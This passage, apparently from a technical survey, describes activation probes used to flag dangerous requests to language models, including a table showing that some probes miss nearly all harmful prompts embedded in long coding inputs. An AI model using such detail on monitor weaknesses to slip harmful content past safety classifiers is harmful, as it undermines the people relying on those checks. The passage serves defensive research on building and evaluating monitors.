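An audit covers only the data and versions that the developer ran, but for some simple formats, software can prove more. *Certified Splitting* (2026) describes a program that decides whether two sets of token rules ever divide an input differently, and gives an example if they do. It applies to tokenizers that always take the longest possible match, which BPE doesn't do. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025) derives a grammar from a parser's code and compares it with the official one. The comparison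 showed that one JSON parser accepted input that the standard grammar forbids. Such tools can't handle every program, but they reduce the manual work of extracting a grammar.

### Classifiers that use the model's own activations

A probe works on the target model's internal activity (its activations), so it needs no tokenizer or template of its own and covers exactly the tokens the model receives.

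In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built probes at Anthropic to detect dangerous requests and answers in live conversations. The probe calculates a score at each token from the activations in all the model's layers. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 neighboring tokens so that one unusual token wouldn't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. Probes need very little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

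In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. But the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

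A filter that receives the right tokens can still misclassify them, especially in long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests about cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each probe missed and its false alarms on long prompts from ordinary coding traffic.

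| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weighting of tokens) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average over ten neighboring tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest single-token scores, 20 combined | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

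A simple average of the token scores missed nearly every harmful request in a long prompt because the surrounding code pulled the average down. Using the highest single-token score caught them all but also flagged most of the harmless prompts. Averaging over short windows struck a good balance between missed requests and false alarms, and it didn't need long training examples, which made training 22 times as expensive. A filter that combines chunk scores faces the same choice between the mean and the maximum.

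Neither group tested its probes on training data. A fine-tuning service could run its customers' examples through the base model and apply a probe before training. In pretraining, the new model has no useful activations at first, so the developer would need an older model, ideally with the same tokenizer. A probe fitted to the starting weights may become less accurate as fine-tuning changes them, which is a reason to finish the check before the first update. The probe would still need the loss mask as a separate input, because a model's activations don't show which tokens the trainer will include in the loss.
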